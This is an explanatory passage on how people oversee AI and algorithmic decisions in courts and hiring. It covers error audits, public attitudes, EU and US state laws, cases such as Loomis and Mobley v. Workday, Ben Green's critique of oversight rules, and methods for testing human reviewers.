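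Invented cases are also unusually easy to catch, because anyone who looks one up will find nothing. Someone has to read a real case to discover that a tool has misdescribed it, or read the file to discover that a summary left out a fact. One judge told Jaitley et al. about a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified. A summary that omitted a real witness would have been harder to spot. Invented citations may therefore be the best-known errors without being the most common or most harmful.

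No one can calculate an error rate from these incidents, because no one knows how many rulings AI contributed to or how many errors went unnoticed. Three bad rulings would be a rate of 0.3 per cent if AI had contributed to 1,000 rulings, but 0.003 per cent if it had contributed to 100,000.

An audit can produce a rate, because the researchers start with a set of cases and check all of them. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, did this for 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. Courts issue these when a defendant doesn't respond, so there is usually no opposing lawyer to point out mistakes. They found that:

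- 4 per cent had major defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely
- 10 per cent had inconsistencies that required a smaller judgment
- 32 per cent had errors that needed amending before judgment.

These are failures of ordinary human review, so they would not appear in a list of AI incidents. In 4 per cent of the cases, the court ordered someone to pay when it should not have granted the judgment at all. It would be unfair to compare AI-assisted rulings with those of an error-free court. Worledge and colleagues have built what they call a proof of concept, an assistant that quotes the relevant passages from the filings so that staff can check its advice. A court could test whether it reduces errors in daily use by randomly assigning it to some cases and auditing those with and without it.

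### Recruiters' accounts

Interviews with recruiters reveal more about what they want from software than about how they use its rankings. Lashkari and Cheng (2023), in *Finding the Magic Sauce*, interviewed ten people with experience of hiring decisions in the technology industry and eight recent job seekers. The interviews covered three possible tools: an automatic candidate filter, a dashboard to support interviews, and a bot that conducts interviews by itself.

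In Lashkari and Cheng's study, recruiters and job seekers both wanted employers to state a job's requirements clearly and to assess candidates as "whole individuals". Both groups also worried about how well the technology worked and about losing human contact. Recruiters talked more about their own cognitive biases and wanted help during interviews, while job seekers wanted a healthier relationship with the company. Lashkari and Cheng conclude that tools should help people make decisions rather than decide for them.

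That conclusion reflects the preferences of only ten recruiters, six of whom worked for companies that sell personnel technology and services. The interviews ended in May 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. A recruiter who believes in assessing the whole person may still read only the first page of a ranked list, or only the grades, as micro1's recruiters usually did.

For *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), Elmira van den Broek, Anastasia Sergeeva and Marleen Huysman spent two years observing developers as they built a hiring algorithm for a large international organisation. The developers had wanted to keep hiring experts out of the process because they believed an algorithm could learn from data without them. They found that they needed the experts after all, and the two groups arrived at a way of working that combined machine learning with the experts' knowledge.

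This fits Robert Holt's view that making a formula also takes judgement, but it is a single case. Combining the two kinds of knowledge does not guarantee better hires, and recruiters' opinions can't show whether it improves hiring, since most recruiters in the Philippine trial underestimated the AI interviews.

### Fairness as the public sees it

In surveys, the public prefers human decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 per cent of Americans found it unacceptable to use risk scores for people up for parole, and 42 per cent found it acceptable. Most were also sceptical about automated decisions in employment and finance. A parole board can depart from a risk score, so keeping a human in charge does not remove the objection.

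The same review describes a 2024 study by Kim and Peng, who asked Americans about AI that makes judicial decisions. People generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI more than the majority did. One possible reason is that they expect less fairness from human judges. If so, their answers reflect dissatisfaction with the courts as much as approval of AI.

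In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested whether a hearing changes how fair people think an AI judge is. In two experiments, ordinary people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than proceedings before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI proceedings included a hearing, and when the AI judge's decision was easier to interpret. The preference for human judges seemed to come mainly from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness. If so, it might weaken as people come to trust the technology, but that would not affect role reversal or the other moral arguments for human judges.

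The participants were imagining a court, and people's views can change once they have experienced the real process. Court staff told Esthappan that some bail hearings last only 30 seconds. A defendant who has been through one of these hearings might see less difference between a human judge and a machine than someone who pictures a patient judge listening to both sides.

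## Laws and court rules that require a human

In Europe and several American states, the law now treats a decision differently if a person took part in it. Some laws restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, while others apply to any tool with enough influence over the person who decides. Courts also have their own rules about what judges may leave to software. Because the laws cover different degrees of automation, the same hiring software can be subject to strict requirements in one state and none in another.

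### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. An employer that relies on a contract or on consent must let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. An EU directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

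In guidelines they revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities interpreted "solely" to include decisions with only token human involvement. An employer therefore cannot avoid the rule by having someone click "confirm". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

A ruling on credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), went further. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked how her score worked, SCHUFA outlined the method but kept the weights secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The court nevertheless held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, for these reasons:

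1. "Decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a probability about someone.
2. SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant.

The court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how the score was weighted.

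The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells applicant scores. If an employer rejects nearly everyone who scores below 70, the score may count as the decision even though a recruiter signs every rejection. But the court set no percentage for "almost all", and its ruling concerned a score that one firm produced and another used. An employer that builds its own tool can explain it, so the gap that worried the court would not arise.

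Proving that an employer relies on a score is also hard, because decisions can match a score without being based on it. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about 70 per cent of hearings where the judge had not seen it. A bank that studied each applicant's accounts might likewise refuse most low scorers without knowing their scores. The European judges did not have to address this problem, because they accepted the German court's findings that the banks relied on the score.

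### Tools that only prepare a decision

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and helping a judge research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a set of facts. The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed tool if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the tool's intended purpose must be one of these:

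- to perform a narrow procedural task
- to improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- to find patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- to do a preparatory task for an assessment.

A tool that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption from high-risk status. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work. A program that scores résumés therefore remains high-risk no matter how carefully a recruiter reads them, while one that only converts résumés to a standard format could be exempt.

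In court, it is less clear which tools are only preparatory. A tool that puts the events in a case file in order seems preparatory, but one that tells a judge whether the law supports a party's argument, as a Florida judge has asked an AI tool to do, is much closer to applying the law. The exemption also depends on what the developer intended the tool to do, and the developer is the first to assess whether the exemption applies. But a chronology that omits a defendant's hospital stay can determine the outcome of a case even if its developer meant it only as preparation. A tool's effect on the decision is therefore a better guide than its developer's intention. In SCHUFA, the European court refused to treat the credit score as merely preparatory because of its effect on the bank's decision.

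According to Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, AI may support a judge's decision-making but not replace it, and the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Article 26 requires employers and courts that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of the system's mistakes that overseers must catch.

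### Tools that replace or assist a person

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first proposed to regulate even tools that only help a person decide. CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) covered any score that a reviewer used as a "key factor". The agency's board adopted a much narrower version in July 2025. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains, the adopted version covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement.

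According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, human involvement in this version of the rules requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

The regulations cover hiring. From January 2027, employers must notify applicants before using a covered tool. According to Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, the notice must explain how to opt out or, where an exception applies, how to appeal to a human reviewer. But another firm, Littler, points out that an employer can take a tool outside the regulations by adding a reviewer who passes the three-part test. The duties could therefore apply to a simple rule that automatically rejects applicants who lack a certificate, but not to a language model that ranks every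 applicant for such a reviewer.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets a wider test. From January 2027, it applies to tools that "materially influence" important decisions, including those about employment. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the act does not automatically exclude decisions that a person reviews. An employer could still argue that its reviewers judge each case so independently that the tool does not affect the outcome. But it could not prove this from its ordinary records, which show only how often reviewers agreed with the tool.

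Under Colorado's act, applicants rejected with the help of a covered tool can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, have training and authority, know the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". Employers must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act also excludes tools that just summarise or organise information for a person, provided they produce no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the outcome. It may therefore not cover a summary that leaves out the most important line of a résumé, even though the omission can hurt the applicant as much as a low score.

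Connecticut's 2026 act uses similar language. The legal site LexBlog reports that it covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning that the output meaningfully alters the outcome. Employers must start telling applicants and employees about such tools on 1 October 2027, according to FordHarrison's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Transparency Requirements for Employers* (2026). Moore & Van Allen's summary, *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave*, says the act also provides for an appeal with human review where technically feasible.

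New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow interpretation, a score counts only if the employer considers nothing else, gives the score more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgments. Employers with a covered tool must notify candidates and publish the results of an independent bias audit. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes, but does not measure the tool's accuracy.

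Few employers seem to have published anything. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The rest may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered, and one that believes its recruiters' judgement outweighs the score can conclude that it has nothing to publish. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had examined 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

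Consider how these laws would treat an invented employer whose recruiter sees a score for each applicant, reads the résumé carefully, gives the score about a third of the weight and can override it:

| Law | Does it cover the tool? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, unless low scores lead to rejection almost every time |
| EU AI Act | Yes, because the tool profiles applicants |
| California's privacy regulations | No, if the recruiter passes the three-part test |
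| Colorado's act | Yes, if the score affects who is chosen |
| Connecticut's act | Yes, if the score meaningfully alters who is chosen |
| New York City's law | Only if the score outweighs every other factor or can overrule them |

If the recruiter stopped reading the résumés and rejected anyone with a low score, all six would probably apply. California's regulations therefore give employers the clearest incentive to have a careful reviewer, but they don't protect applicants if the employer only appears to have one and nobody checks.

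### Dismissals that need corroboration

California has since gone further for existing employees. The governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and a summary in National Law Review describes it as the first state law to require meaningful human oversight of certain AI-assisted employment decisions. The act takes effect on 1 July 2027. The legislative tracking site GovBuddy reproduces the full text in *SB 947* (2026).

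The act forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, defined as someone who already works for the employer. It does not require human corroboration for hiring. An earlier version had a broader definition of employment decisions that included hiring, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final text left that definition out.

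An employer that relies primarily on a system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If the person cannot do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and that a person corroborated the output. If someone shows in a legal case that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or that it did not rely primarily on the system. This helps employees, who cannot see what the reviewer did.

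However, the requirement allows the reviewer to corroborate the decision with the same data that the system used. Suppose software recommends dismissing a delivery driver for long unexplained stops, and the cause is a faulty GPS device. A reviewer who checks the GPS records will find the stops and confirm the recommendation. Calling a customer or checking the delivery receipts would reveal the mistake, but under the act, checking the GPS records is enough.

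### Judges who must decide for themselves

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied a similar idea to judges, ruling that a risk score may not be "determinative". Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was secret, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

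The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges could use COMPAS. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the score must include warnings that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that some studies have raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

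An appeal court can check whether a judge gave reasons besides the score, but not whether those reasons alone would have led to the same sentence. The judge in Loomis's case said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and he may have been right. But a judge who has already seen a score can't know for certain what he would have done without it. If a serious offence justifies anything from three to six years, a high score could move the sentence from four years to six, and the offence would still independently justify either. The warnings call for caution but don't indicate how far a judge should trust a particular defendant's score.

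England and Wales have a broader rule that covers all AI tools. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), dated 9 October, says that the courts will adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), the statement bars AI tools from determining the outcome of a case or displacing a judge's reasoning. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it.

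How hard it is for a judge to check AI output depends on the output. In 2023 Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. He explained that he had been about to do the task himself and could recognise an acceptable answer, so checking it was easy. A summary is harder to check because it may leave out something important. If a tool reduced a 300-page file to five pages, a judge might check every statement in the summary within an hour, but she would have to read all 300 pages to find out what it omitted, and then the tool would have saved her no time. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) reports that the courts are already piloting document summarisation.

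Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior English judge, has warned that formal control may not be enough. In a lecture reported in The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*, she said the danger was a "gradual drift" towards standardised outcomes through standardised prompts, summaries and risk scores. Judges could lose some of their independence even if they approved every output, because the same software would have selected what each of them saw.

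### Who answers for a rejection

An employer that lets software reject applicants is still responsible for unlawful discrimination. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, tests whether the software's supplier is responsible too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs he applied for through Workday's platform. One rejection reportedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

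Workday argued, much as SCHUFA had, that it only provided tools and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to pursue the claim that Workday was the employers' agent, because he alleged that the employers had delegated to its software their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She distinguished the software from a spreadsheet or an email program, which takes no part in the choice. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and the case was still under way in autumn 2026.

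If Judge Lin's reasoning holds, a software company faces more legal risk when employers delegate decisions to its product than when their recruiters make the decisions themselves. The company therefore has a reason to help recruiters examine its recommendations, but also a reason to specify in its contracts that recruiters make every decision, whether or not they do in practice. The time stamp on Mobley's rejection is better evidence of who decided than such a clause, because the rejection was sent in the middle of the night, when few recruiters read applications.

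Other anti-discrimination rules apply even when a person makes the decision. Since October 2025, regulations adopted by California's Civil Rights Council have covered tools that only facilitate a human decision, according to a comparison of state laws in National Law Review. The regulations make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim. Connecticut's act has a similar provision and adds that using an automated tool "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination complaint, as quoted by the auditing firm BABL AI. Under these rules, an employer's tests of its tool may matter more than whether a recruiter approved the output.

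### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from a tool's advice, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them have two flaws: people cannot reliably provide the oversight required, and the policies make flawed tools look acceptable by giving the impression that somebody will catch their mistakes. His experiments with Yiling Chen found that people used risk scores poorly.

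Evidence on how people use algorithmic advice considerably supports the first claim. Recruiters overrode good recommendations and followed racially biased ones, and most judges in one large city did worse than the tool that advised them. Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias does not solve this, because a person can know about the bias without knowing which recommendation is wrong. Nearly all these laws also require that people have the authority to override recommendations, which does harm if they use it on the wrong cases.

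His second claim is harder to establish because it is about what would happen without the rules, and a court or agency might have bought the same tool anyway. *Loomis* fits his account, since the court allowed judges to consider a secret formula partly because they would have the discretion and information to disagree with it. California's privacy regulations fit it even better. Under those rules, an employer that adds a qualified reviewer no longer has to tell applicants about the tool, although the tool's accuracy has not changed. The CPPA also deleted language about evaluating the need for human involvement from its risk assessment requirements, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

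Colorado's act is less vulnerable to this criticism, because having a human reviewer does not exempt the employer from notifying applicants. The employer must also offer a review to rejected applicants who ask for one. Such a review is easier than checking a stream of recommendations for errors, because the applicant can point to the mistake, such as a criminal record that belongs to someone else with the same name. Green's evidence mostly concerns people who had no such help. Review on request still depends on applicants knowing that something went wrong, and Colorado's right to correct false data does not extend to predictions or scores.

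Defenders of the rules can also reply that people are owed an answer from a human, whether or not that human makes the result more accurate. This argument supports a law that gives the human decision-maker time and makes them explain the decision, but it doesn't justify relying on them as a safeguard or relaxing other checks because they are present.

Green wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm before adopting it, produce evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. He does not conclude that machines should decide alone. His proposal would put the burden on the institution instead of the official at the end of the process. It suits courts and public agencies better than private employers, who do not normally ask the public to approve how they hire.

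### Evidence a regulator could require

A regulator could ask an employer to test its reviewers instead of merely describing them. The employer would mix files with known correct answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, some with a wrong recommendation from the tool and some with a right one. Let *e* be the share of the tool's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and *r* the share of right ones that they reverse. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, review makes decisions more accurate only when

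*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*.

Suppose the tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewers correct 30 per cent of its wrong recommendations but reverse 10 per cent of its right ones. They would remove 30 errors and add 90, raising the total from 100 to 160. To reduce the total, they would have to reverse fewer than about 3.3 per cent of the right recommendations. An employer that reported only how many errors its reviewers caught would leave out the errors they added.

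Test files have to be realistic, since obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. A court could not give judges false risk scores in real bail hearings, but it could use closed cases in training sessions. Judges who know they are being tested will probably take more care than they do when court is busy.

Regulators also need evidence about applicants nobody reviews, such as the other 950 when a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 1,000 ranked applications. The employer could pick 100 of the 950 at random and have a recruiter read their applications without seeing their ranks, which would take five hours at three minutes each. If the recruiter thought 8 deserved an interview, the best estimate for all 950 would be 76, with a plausible range of about 40 to 140. This estimate would be rough, but much more informative than a statement that a human makes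 the final decision. It would still rely on the recruiter's opinion, so some employers might also interview a few of these applicants.

If a law depends on whether a tool influences decisions, as in Colorado or under the SCHUFA ruling, the regulator could require a trial like Dane County's, which hid the score in a random share of cases. It could also ask for records of which documents reviewers opened and for how long. Colorado requires employers to keep compliance records for three years, but the examples in its act are version numbers, change logs and documentation of changes to reduce harm, none of which shows whether a reviewer read anything. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on human review by January 2027, and these could specify what evidence would show that a reviewer "does not default to the system output".

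Small employers could not produce reliable figures alone. If reviewers correct 30 per cent of the wrong recommendations in a test, the margin of error is about 6 points when the test contains 200 wrong recommendations, but about 20 points when it contains only 20. Software companies could run the tests across many customers, as long as a regulator or independent auditor chose the files and saw all the results. Even then, no one could tell from a vendor's average whether a particular employer gave its reviewers enough time, so the employer would still have to supply its own records of what its reviewers read.
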